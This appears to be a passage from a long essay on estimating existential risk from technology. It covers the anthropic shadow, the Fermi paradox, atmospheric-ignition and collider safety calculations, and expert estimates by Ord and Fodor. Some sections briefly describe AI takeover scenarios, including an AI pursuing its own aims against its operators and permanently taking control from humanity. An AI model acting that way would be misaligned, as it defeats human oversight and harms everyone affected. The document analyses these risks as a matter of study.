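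In the working paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this is a mistake. He agrees that survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, because frequent deadly eruptions would probably have killed them. He argues that the two effects cancel, so the frequency they observe is a fair guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

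Suppose, for example, that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They want to compare two possible values for the true chance of an eruption per period, one in two and one in 11.

- If they take their survival for granted, a single eruption is about 3.9 times as likely under the higher rate. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasize.
- But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 39 per cent under the lower rate and 0.14 per cent under the higher one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1.
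- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

The factor of 5.5 correctly answers a different question: how much lower than the true rate the frequency in the survivors' record will tend to be when that rate is already known.

Thomas argues that evidence should be judged by how likely it is under each hypothesis, even if a person could not have obtained different evidence. He therefore rejects a reply that defenders of the anthropic shadow might make, that people can't count their own survival as evidence because they could never have observed anything else. He compares this to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching no small fish normally tells the person fishing nothing about whether the pond has any. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small ones.

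Thomas also imagines a Martian who has been watching the Earth. Her existence never depended on what happened here, so no selection effect applies to her, and she can reasonably conclude from the Earth's long survival that deadly eruptions are rare. A person on Earth could know everything she knows, except that one knows "I am the human" and the other "I am the Martian". He doesn't see how that difference could be evidence about the rate of eruptions.

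The comparison seems right if the Martian had always been watching the Earth. If she had searched a million planets for one that still had life, she could learn much less from its survival, just as we can learn little about people's diet from their health if we chose them because they are 100 years old. Philosophers disagree about which case is closer to ours, because they disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Thomas acknowledges that his treatment of this is likely to be controversial. He makes a good case that people shouldn't correct the historical record by the factor of 5.5, but he hasn't settled the wider dispute.

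The length of the record matters more for natural disasters than this dispute might suggest. Thomas reworks a 2019 estimate of the natural risk of extinction by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. He finds that humanity's survival for about 200,000 years supports a yearly risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of seven in 100,000. (Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the selection effect by using the ages of planets, which Thomas considers unnecessary.) But people have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years and gene splicing for about 50, so no comparably long record exists for modern technology.

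Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards and say that deep history generally gives little information about man-made ones. The dispute still affects what our survival shows about the urn. If 1 per cent of inventions were fatal, the chance of making 1,000 without disaster would be about one in 23,000. Thomas would treat the clean record as strong evidence against a share that high. Someone who believes in the shadow would say that survivors see a clean record whatever the share. That would remove a reason to think black balls are rare without giving any reason to think they are common, so people would be left with whatever they believed beforehand.

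The anthropic shadow is also much weaker for catastrophes that leave survivors. Harling replied to Sempere that Bostrom's black balls needn't cause extinction. People living under a permanent world tyranny, or in the ruins of a civilization that never recovered, could look back on what had happened. The absence of such catastrophes from our own past is therefore ordinary evidence, limited by the short record but not subject to any special bias.

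### The silent sky

Other civilizations, if there were any, would provide a record of survival that didn't depend on our own luck. Astronomers have found no sign of any. This is called the Fermi paradox because, as Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) notes, even a tiny chance of aliens around each star should produce thousands of civilizations nearby.

In 1996 the economist Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever prevents lifeless matter from turning into a civilization that spreads among the stars. That process has many steps, including the origin of life, complex cells, intelligence and advanced technology. We see no sign of other civilizations, which suggests that at least one step is extremely unlikely. If that step is the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, but if it comes after advanced technology, nearly every civilization that reaches our stage fails,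 and we should expect to fail too. Bostrom has written that he hopes searches for life on Mars find nothing, because life that arose there independently would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the filter is more likely to be ahead.

A familiar explanation of the silence is that civilizations "have blown themselves up". Quartz's *We may have answered the Fermi Paradox* lists it with the ideas that aliens are hiding or in suspended animation, and Sotos meant his model of bioterrorism to explain the silence too. But even if civilizations do destroy themselves, we could learn little about N from that, since one badly controlled power that every civilization discovers would be enough. Also, not every catastrophe would explain the silence. If a civilization's machines destroyed their makers and then spread through the galaxy, astronomers might be able to see the machines.

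Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that there may be no paradox to explain. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of stars, the chance that life begins on a suitable planet and the chance that it becomes intelligent. They tend to enter a single best guess for each factor. But some of these factors, above all the chance that life begins, are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and a single guess leaves out the real possibility that one of them is tiny.

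Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance of a civilization arising around any one of them is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a million billion. In the first case we should expect about 100 civilizations, and in the second almost certainly none. The average is about 50, which makes an empty galaxy seem very unlikely, even though its probability is about 50 per cent. Using estimates of the real uncertainties, Sandberg and colleagues find a substantial chance that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. They conclude that we don't need to assume civilizations inevitably fail to explain why we see no others.

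The result depends on how much weight we give to very small chances of life beginning, and biologists know of only one planet where it did. It also doesn't rule out self-destruction. If life is rare, we would detect no other technological civilizations whether or not they usually survive, so detecting none is poor evidence about their survival.

The sky's silence is weaker evidence of self-destruction the more likely it already seemed that life is rare. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that technological civilizations nearly always destroy themselves, and that the sky would be silent if and only if this were true or life were rare. If they had put the chance that life is rare at 10 per cent, the silence should raise their probability of self-destruction from 10 to about 53 per cent. If they had put it at 50 per cent, the probability should rise to 18 per cent, and if at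 90 per cent, only to 11. Someone persuaded by Sandberg and colleagues should therefore be only slightly more worried by the silence.

### If invention speeds up

Laplace's rule depends on the number of inventions, not years, so the risk per century rises with the pace of invention. Suppose the next 1,000 inventions would take a century at the present pace. A tenfold increase in pace would bring 10,000 in that time, and the risk for the century under a uniform prior would rise from 50 to about 91 per cent. Under Haldane's even odds it would rise only from 0.05 to 0.09 per cent. How much a faster pace matters therefore depends on how strongly one already expects the urn to contain black balls.

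Nielsen thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every mental task and can also act in the physical world, could be a "supercharger" for science. He thinks it might quickly uncover recipes for ruin that would otherwise have taken centuries to find, because anyone who could build one such mind could make a million copies and run each a thousand times faster.

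AI can already do some technical work much faster than people. Nielsen's example is AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that produces computer chip layouts in hours, where engineers would take weeks or months. But speeding up one stage of a project has a limited effect on the whole. If layout took a fifth of the time needed to develop a chip and AI reduced it to nothing, development would be only 1.25 times as fast. AI would have to remove half of the total time to double the pace, and 97.5 per cent to fit 200 years of discovery into five.

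That standard is hard to meet, particularly in biology, where cells take time to grow and animals take time to fall ill. A million tireless scientists could choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but they couldn't make each one finish a thousand times sooner. Nielsen's "centuries" could still be right for dangers that depend mainly on calculation or on a few well-chosen experiments, but it is less convincing for those that need a long series of experiments, each building on the results of the last.

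Nielsen also thinks that superintelligence might uncover dangers that people would never have found. N includes only the powers that continued development could reach, so in that case superintelligence would increase N as well as the speed at which people reached each power. Humanity's survival so far would also be a worse guide, because it reflects only the technologies that human inventors happened to find, and a machine might search in very different places.

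## Calculations that test single candidates

Physicists can test a candidate that is specific enough without knowing how many technologies are dangerous. They can calculate whether the feared process would happen, and sometimes check whether the conditions for it have already occurred in nature. They have ruled out several candidates this way, though with less certainty than some published numbers imply.

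### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Teller worried that an atomic bomb would heat the surrounding air enough for nuclei in it to fuse. The energy released might heat the air nearby, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The best-known account of why this would not happen is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. It may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly, because they wrote it more than a year after the first test.

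The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss is radiation from hot electrons, which passes through the air without heating it much. Konopinski and his colleagues found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed every collision would cause a reaction.

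The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where energy losses were only about 1.6 times gains. They thought only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and that such a large fireball would lose energy in another way, making a chain reaction impossible. They still allowed for a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. They called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

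The Trinity test of July 1945 did not ignite the air, but it released only about 20 kilotonnes, so it was weak evidence about bigger bombs. Later tests of hydrogen bombs, some of them more than a thousand times as powerful, were better evidence. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a nuclear detonation could not spread through the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They found that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains and a bomb of 20 million megatonnes, about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested.

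None of this work produced a probability, although a famous one is associated with it. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. He asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

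### A calculation that failed

Nine years after Trinity, designers at the same laboratory miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. They expected about 6 megatonnes, and the bomb yielded 15 when it was tested in March 1954. They had counted on the lithium-6 in its fuel and treated the lithium-7 as inert, but the lithium-7 also reacted and supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Castle Bravo was a small example of what Bostrom calls a hidden accident.

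In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) class Castle Bravo as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics but left out an important reaction. A calculation can also fail because the theory behind it is incomplete. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it. Simple mistakes can also cause failures. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

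Castle Bravo released 2.5 times as much energy as its designers expected. If Konopinski and his colleagues had underestimated the energy gained from fusion by the same factor, their narrowest margin of 1.6 would have disappeared. They had some protection because they had deliberately exaggerated the gains, whereas the Castle Bravo team was trying to predict the actual yield. But exaggerating the gains from known reactions doesn't protect against a reaction that everybody has left out.

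### Experiments that nature has already run

In 2000 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, began smashing gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. Brookhaven's safety review, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways this could happen:

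- A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.
- Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent collision might tip it into a more stable one. The change, called vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A collision might create a strangelet, a small lump of hypothetical "strange matter". Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks, and strange matter would contain strange quarks as well. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole planet.

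Jaffe and colleagues relied on theory to assess the risk of black holes. Even under generous assumptions, they found that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10^22 times too weak to form one. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind the claim that colliders of that period couldn't make black holes. Theory can change after an experiment has been approved, which is one reason to look for evidence that depends less on theory.

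Cosmic rays are particles, including atomic nuclei, that travel through space at enormous speeds. They have been hitting moons, stars and each other for billions of years. If collisions like those at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) could cause a disaster, some of these natural collisions should have caused one already.

The argument works best for vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us by now. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in its planned ten years. If 10^47 natural collisions caused no disaster, the chance per collision is probably no more than about one in 10^47, and the risk from RHIC no more than about 2 in 10^36. Gold nuclei are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the bound for gold is weaker, at 2 in 10^26.

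The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron on its surface about 10^28 times without producing a strangelet that turned the Moon into strange matter. But a cosmic ray that hits the Moon drives the debris forward at high speed, so a strangelet might break up before it could come to rest and start growing. In a collider the nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost stationary.

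Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. This limit does not apply if strangelets live long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before they reach a star.

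The bounds on the risk from RHIC's planned ten years of operation depend heavily on such assumptions. The last column of the table shows the expected number of deaths if the risk were as high as each bound allows, calculated by multiplying the bound by six billion, roughly the world's population at the time.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
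| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Rarity of supernovae, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

### How people used the bounds

Kent thought the physicists had presented these bounds as far more reassuring than they were. The first version of the Brookhaven review gave weaker bounds, the weakest about one in 10,000, and said that this still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase and recalculated the bounds to make them ten times tighter. Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiments based partly on the original version, and in April 2003 he found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers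 to it.

Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But their bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million per decade, which over 50 million decades gives an expected total of one catastrophe. The bound was therefore consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed during that time.

Kent objected more broadly that a small probability of killing everyone can still be a large expected loss. He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a bound that allows 120 expected deaths isn't enough on its own. He compared the bound with British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of events that might kill a handful of people below about one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the whole human population would require a risk below about one in 10^15 a year, even without giving any weight to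 future generations.

In a note added in 2015 he identified a further weakness. If the true risk were exactly at one of the bounds based on the Moon, the Moon would still have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving until now, so its survival is weak evidence that the risk is lower. Bounds with the conventional 95 per cent confidence would be about three times as high.

These are good criticisms of the bounds, but they don't make a strangelet more likely. A bound only limits how high the risk could be, and Kent acknowledged that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. Jaffe and colleagues also say their case rests mainly on theory. They considered each of the four conditions for a disaster unlikely: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, collisions would have to produce these lumps, and the lumps would have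 to be negatively charged. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which assessed the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, reported that data from RHIC itself had since strengthened the case against strangelets.

### What the Earth's age adds

Another gap in the cosmic-ray argument is that only people on surviving planets can make it. This observation selection effect matters most for vacuum decay, because no one could see it destroy other regions of space first. It would arrive as fast as the light from that destruction.

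Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided this problem by using the Earth's formation date. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would survive for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose a catastrophe struck each region once every billion years on average. The Earth's region would have had to survive 4.1 billion years longer than that of a planet formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang, and the chance of that would be about one in 60.

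Tegmark and Bostrom used an estimate of when habitable planets formed to conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given region no more than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature would trigger the feared disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. If so, the risk from colliders is at most about one in 10^12 a year.

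On Kent's measure, that bound allows about 0.06 expected deaths in ten years, far fewer than the 120 he objected to but still about 1,000 times the standard he derived from the nuclear waste rules. The bound depends on the model of planet formation and on the factor of 1,000 used to derive it, and either could be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues think that this last kind of doubt should be part of the calculation. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability also has to cover the possibility that it isn't:

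total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

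Refining the original calculation would hardly change the reader's total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below one in 10^40 in a talk. If that figure replaced the one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a million.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw seems realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one is about 0.3 per cent. The RHIC argument had a flaw because it did not account for a selection effect, which Tegmark and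 Bostrom corrected after the collider had been running for five years.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make the process dangerous, so the reader has to estimate this risk from whatever else they know about the process. Someone who thinks dangerous strangelets are very unlikely on other grounds might put it at one in a billion instead of one in 1,000. The second term then falls to one in 10^12, and the report's original estimate is almost unchanged. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody had given a substantive argument for a very low figure for the LHC. Their formula therefore shows that a very small published risk is believable only if people also have good reasons to expect safety when the main argument fails, but it doesn't show that colliders are dangerous.

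Several arguments that could fail separately can provide such reasons. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Mangano used three of them for black holes at the LHC:

- Several physical theories imply that microscopic black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep any electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth is still here.
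- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the planet's natural lifetime or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

If each argument had a one in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The true chance is probably higher, because a mistake about gravity could affect more than one argument. The three together still make a much stronger case than any one alone.

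### What nature has not tried

People have used the same kind of reasoning about ice-nine, the fictional ice that freezes oceans. If it formed easily, some water would have turned into it by chance long ago, and we would not be here. But as Nielsen points out, a directed search can find what chance has missed, so the argument is strong only if a few molecules could start the ice by accident, and weak if it takes thousands in a precise arrangement.

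DNA shows how large the difference between chance and deliberate search can be. A sequence of 100 letters can take about 1.6 × 10^60 forms. Perhaps 10^40 cells have lived on Earth. If each had produced a million new random sequences, the chance of any of them producing one particular sequence would be less than one in 100 trillion. A laboratory that knows which sequence it wants can make it in a day or so. Evolution does better than random trial because it keeps what works and builds on it, but every step has to be an organism that can survive. Evolution couldn't have produced mirror bacteria, for instance, so their absence over four billion years is no evidence that they would be harmless.

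Collider experimenters choose only the nuclei and the energy, and cosmic rays have already produced similar collisions many times. Atmospheric ignition has no such natural record, but air has a fixed composition and only a few of its nuclei could release much energy by fusing, so Konopinski and his colleagues could check the possible reactions one by one. By contrast, somebody who wants to make a dangerous organism or machine can keep changing the design. If a biologist proved that one altered virus couldn't spread, they might still learn very little about the next one.

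Physics still limits what designers can do, since every self-replicating machine needs energy and raw materials. But these limits usually apply to how fast or how far a machine could spread, and they allow many designs dangerous enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

Ruling out atmospheric ignition and strangelets doesn't lower N, because N never included them. It is also poor evidence that the remaining candidates are false alarms. Physicists could test these two because the processes were simple or had close natural counterparts, and most of the other candidates have neither advantage. Tegmark and Bostrom say their bound doesn't generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear annihilation or disasters caused by engineered microorganisms or nanotechnology.

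## Lists of candidates and expert estimates

When no calculation can settle whether a technology could cause an existential catastrophe, people have to rely on the judgement of those who have studied it. Several researchers have published lists of dangers they think possible, and a few have estimated the probability of each.

### Eleven candidates

Bostrom's 2002 list has 23 entries. Four are catch-alls for unforeseen risks, and many others, such as asteroids, have nothing to do with technology. He ranked the routes to sudden extinction roughly by probability, but only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens.

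Ord's list in *The Precipice*, published 18 years later, has artificial intelligence at the top. Nanotechnology no longer has its own entry. According to Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), it is one of five dangers under "other anthropogenic risks", along with dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and "our most radical scientific experiments". The two lists also differ on natural dangers. Bostrom included asteroids but left out supervolcanoes as too unlikely, whereas Ord thinks supervolcanoes are about 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets to cause an existential catastrophe.

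In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Its questions about extinction named only three technological dangers: AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

The table combines headings that concern the same technology. It also includes mirror bacteria, which have no entry on any of the three lists.

| Candidate | Bostrom, 2002 | Ord, 2020 | Tournament, 2022 | Do experts accept that it could reach existential scale? |
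|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many do, but they dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be and whether survivors could recover |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many do, but some doubt that any pathogen could kill nearly everyone |
| Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many do, but opinions differ widely |
| Greenhouse gases | Yes | Yes | No | Few do, for warming by itself |
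| Resource depletion and other environmental damage | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful, except as an obstacle to recovery from something else |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed, and grey goo now worries Drexler less than deliberate weapons |
| Extreme physics experiments | Yes | Yes | No | No, for the mechanisms that physicists have examined |
| Technology for permanent tyranny | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed, because nobody can show that a regime would last |
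| Uploaded minds (human minds copied onto computers) | Yes | No | No | No agreement, and the technology doesn't exist |
| Microbes brought back from other planets | No | Yes | No | Speculative, since nobody has found any |
| Mirror bacteria | No | No | No | Disputed |

All eleven candidates are disputed. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI have the widest support, but even experts who agree that these three are serious dangers may disagree about whether they could permanently end civilization. The count therefore ranges from zero to eleven, depending on how much agreement is required to include a candidate.

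### Whether AI is one power or many

Advanced AI is the hardest entry to count. Bostrom's list includes a superintelligence that wipes out humanity because somebody gave it the wrong goals, and another that takes over and shapes an advanced civilization according to faulty goals. It also includes a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it to rule the world. Ord has a single entry, "unaligned artificial intelligence", but Aird couldn't tell which of five kinds of catastrophe it covers:

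- an AI system that pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people operating it
- a system that tries to do what its operators want but makes a catastrophic mistake
- a system that faithfully obeys a malicious or power-hungry operator
- a system that gives people what they think they value, which turns out not to be what they would value on reflection
- a system that has no aims of its own but destabilizes something else, such as nuclear deterrence.

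If powers are grouped by what it would take to control them, an AI system that pursues its own aims and an obedient one used by a dictator count separately. Research that made AI systems reliably obedient would help with the first but would do nothing to stop the dictator.

AI could also cause a catastrophe through other technologies. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the tournament's results on AI, reports that participants mentioned nanobots, biological weapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet. If an AI system designed a pathogen that killed everyone, the catastrophe could count under AI, under engineered pathogens or under both. If AI carried a 10 per cent risk, half of it through pathogens, counting that half under both headings would overstate the list's total by five percentage points.

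The clearest approach is to count AI once, for the possibility that it takes control from humanity, and to treat its other effects as changes in the danger from other powers. For example, AI that helps people make pathogens raises p for pathogens, and AI that helps people make vaccines lowers it, but neither adds a new power. This approach still leaves out technologies that only a superintelligence could discover, which can't be listed by name.

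### Estimating what the lists leave out

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch later. If 80 per cent of the marked fish turn up in the later batch, that batch probably contains about 80 per cent of all the fish.

It is tempting to apply it to lists of dangers. Suppose that one list has 10 entries, another has 12, and they share 8. The longer list has caught 80 per cent of the entries on the shorter one. If it has caught 80 per cent of everything, its 12 entries are 80 per cent of 15. In general,

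estimated total = (length of one list × length of the other) ÷ number of shared entries

The two lists contain 14 different entries between them, so the estimate implies that they have missed only one.

The method assumes that a danger's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. But authors read one another's work, and Bostrom and Ord worked for years at the same institute in Oxford. Suppose there are 100 dangers, the literature discusses only 15 of them, and each author picks entries at random from those 15. Lists of 10 and 12 would share 8 entries on average. The estimate would be 15 again, even though the literature had missed 85 dangers.

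Bostrom and Ord each list nine of the candidates in the table above, and eight are on both lists. The formula therefore gives an estimated total of 81 ÷ 8, or about 10.1. The two lists together contain ten different candidates, so the estimate suggests that they missed almost none. But neither has an entry for mirror bacteria, which chemists had warned about in 1992. One could defend the estimate by counting mirror bacteria as engineered pathogens, but any list would look complete if its headings were broad enough.

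Astronomers are in a much better position with asteroids. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says astronomers think there are about 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across in orbits near the Earth, and that they have found about 95 per cent of them. They estimate how many are left partly from changes in the rate of new discoveries, much as biologists do with species. This works because telescopes can scan most of the sky and the missing asteroids are the same kind of object as the ones already found. Comparing lists of dangers can't reveal one that nobody can yet imagine, because it won't be on any of them, even if there are many lists and they were compiled independently.

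Capture-recapture also counts candidates, whether or not they are real dangers. If all 15 in the example were false alarms, the formula would still give 15.

### Ord's figures

Ord estimates the probability that each danger on his list will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His highest figure is 1 in 10, for AI. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen anthropogenic risks each get 1 in 30, and the "other" anthropogenic risks together get 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get 1 in 1,000 each. His figures for natural dangers are all much lower, and the highest are 1 in 10,000 each for supervolcanoes and natural pandemics.

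Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6, or about 16.7 per cent. His separate estimates add up to about 19 per cent, or combine to 17.8 per cent if the dangers are independent. The difference is too small to matter, given that he thinks each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird found that margin surprisingly narrow, and thought it reasonable to be unsure of the order of magnitude for many of these dangers, even after years of research.

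In the interview, Ord explains how he reached some of the figures. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then permanently lose control of its future. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10. He also expects people to respond as the dangers become more obvious. If people continued to mostly ignore the dangers, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. The estimates therefore include a guess about future controls and defences.

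Ord's reason for not making the unforeseen risk lower is that people recognized many of today's dangers only recently, which is also the point of his thought experiment about 1930. He said too that past attempts to predict such dangers weren't very successful. He admitted that he had less of a defence for not making the risk higher. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that a century is a short time for an unknown danger to appear, and Ord agreed that this could be right. He added that there is a decent chance humanity will start to manage such risks better within a hundred years.

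Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, wondered what other dangers could be left, since AI covers computing, pandemics cover the life sciences and nuclear weapons cover physics. An unforeseen danger will probably come from one of these fields, but we can't foresee a danger just by knowing its field. Knowing in 1930 that a new danger would come from physics would not have helped anyone prepare for nuclear weapons.

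### Whether the unknown risks are larger

A pattern in Ord's figures suggests that 1 in 30 may be too low. He gives the lowest probabilities to natural dangers, which have always existed, higher ones to dangers that arose in the twentieth century, such as nuclear war, and the highest to technologies that are still developing. If the pattern continues, technologies nobody has thought of yet could be more dangerous still. There may also be unnoticed ways to cause a catastrophe with existing technology, and these would add to the risk today.

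The pattern depends on when a danger arose, not on when people recognized it. People had been discussing risks from AI since the 1950s, but scientists confirmed that asteroids make impact craters only in 1960 and linked an impact to the extinction of the dinosaurs only in 1980. Ord nevertheless gives asteroids and comets a risk of one in a million, so dangers recognized later aren't always worse.

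New dangers might also look worse than old ones partly because people know less about them. Ord points out that an asteroid impact might seem a very plausible way for humanity to go extinct until one remembers that people have survived for 2,000 centuries. There is no comparable record for AI or engineered pathogens that would lower an initial guess. If this lack of evidence inflates the estimates, there is reason to distrust both the high figures for known technologies and any extrapolation from them.

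Another reason AI may be an exception to the pattern is that a superintelligence could take away humanity's control over its future, which humanity has largely because it is more capable than other species. Few other inventions would change who is in control, so an unknown technology might well be less dangerous than AI even if it were more advanced. This is a reason not to assume the trend will continue, but only if AI becomes as powerful as Ord expects.

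The figures are also hard to compare with anyone else's, because few people have estimated the unknown risk. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" in the next hundred years at 0.1 per cent. Ord's figure is about 33 times as high. They differ less on how the unknown risk compares with the risk from nuclear war. Pamlin and Armstrong thought it was 20 times as high and Ord thinks it is 33 times as high, but Ord's estimate for nuclear war is also much higher than theirs.

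### A critic's arithmetic

James Fodor argues that Ord greatly overestimates the two largest named risks. He puts the risk from AI at 0.05 per cent, 200 times lower than Ord does. (Hadshar's comparison of forecasts gives Fodor's figure as 0.0005 per cent, but his four factors multiply to 0.0005, which is 0.05 per cent.)

Like Ord, Fodor starts from a 50 per cent chance of AI that outperforms people at essentially everything, but they disagree about what would happen next. Fodor gives a 10 per cent chance that such AI would gain the power to dominate humanity, a 10 per cent chance that it would have a reason to, and a 10 per cent chance that its rule would be permanent or lead to extinction. Multiplied together, these give 0.1 per cent, compared with Ord's 20 per cent. Fodor doubts that intelligence alone brings power, since political leaders also need loyalty and cooperation from other people.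 He also doubts that an AI system would necessarily try to maximize anything, or that its aims would stay fixed for ever.

For engineered pandemics, he multiplies five probabilities:

- 1 per cent that a pathogen able to cause extinction is biologically possible
- 10 per cent that people could make it within a century
- 20 per cent that somebody would make and release it
- 10 per cent that the public health response would fail in every major country
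- 10 per cent that tests, treatments and vaccines would come too late.

The result is 2 in a million, roughly 17,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. Fodor's main reason is that extinction would require killing almost everybody. If humanity needed about 7,000 survivors to recover, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of the world's population. The Zaire strain of Ebola, the deadliest known disease that spreads readily between people, kills about 90 per cent of those it infects.

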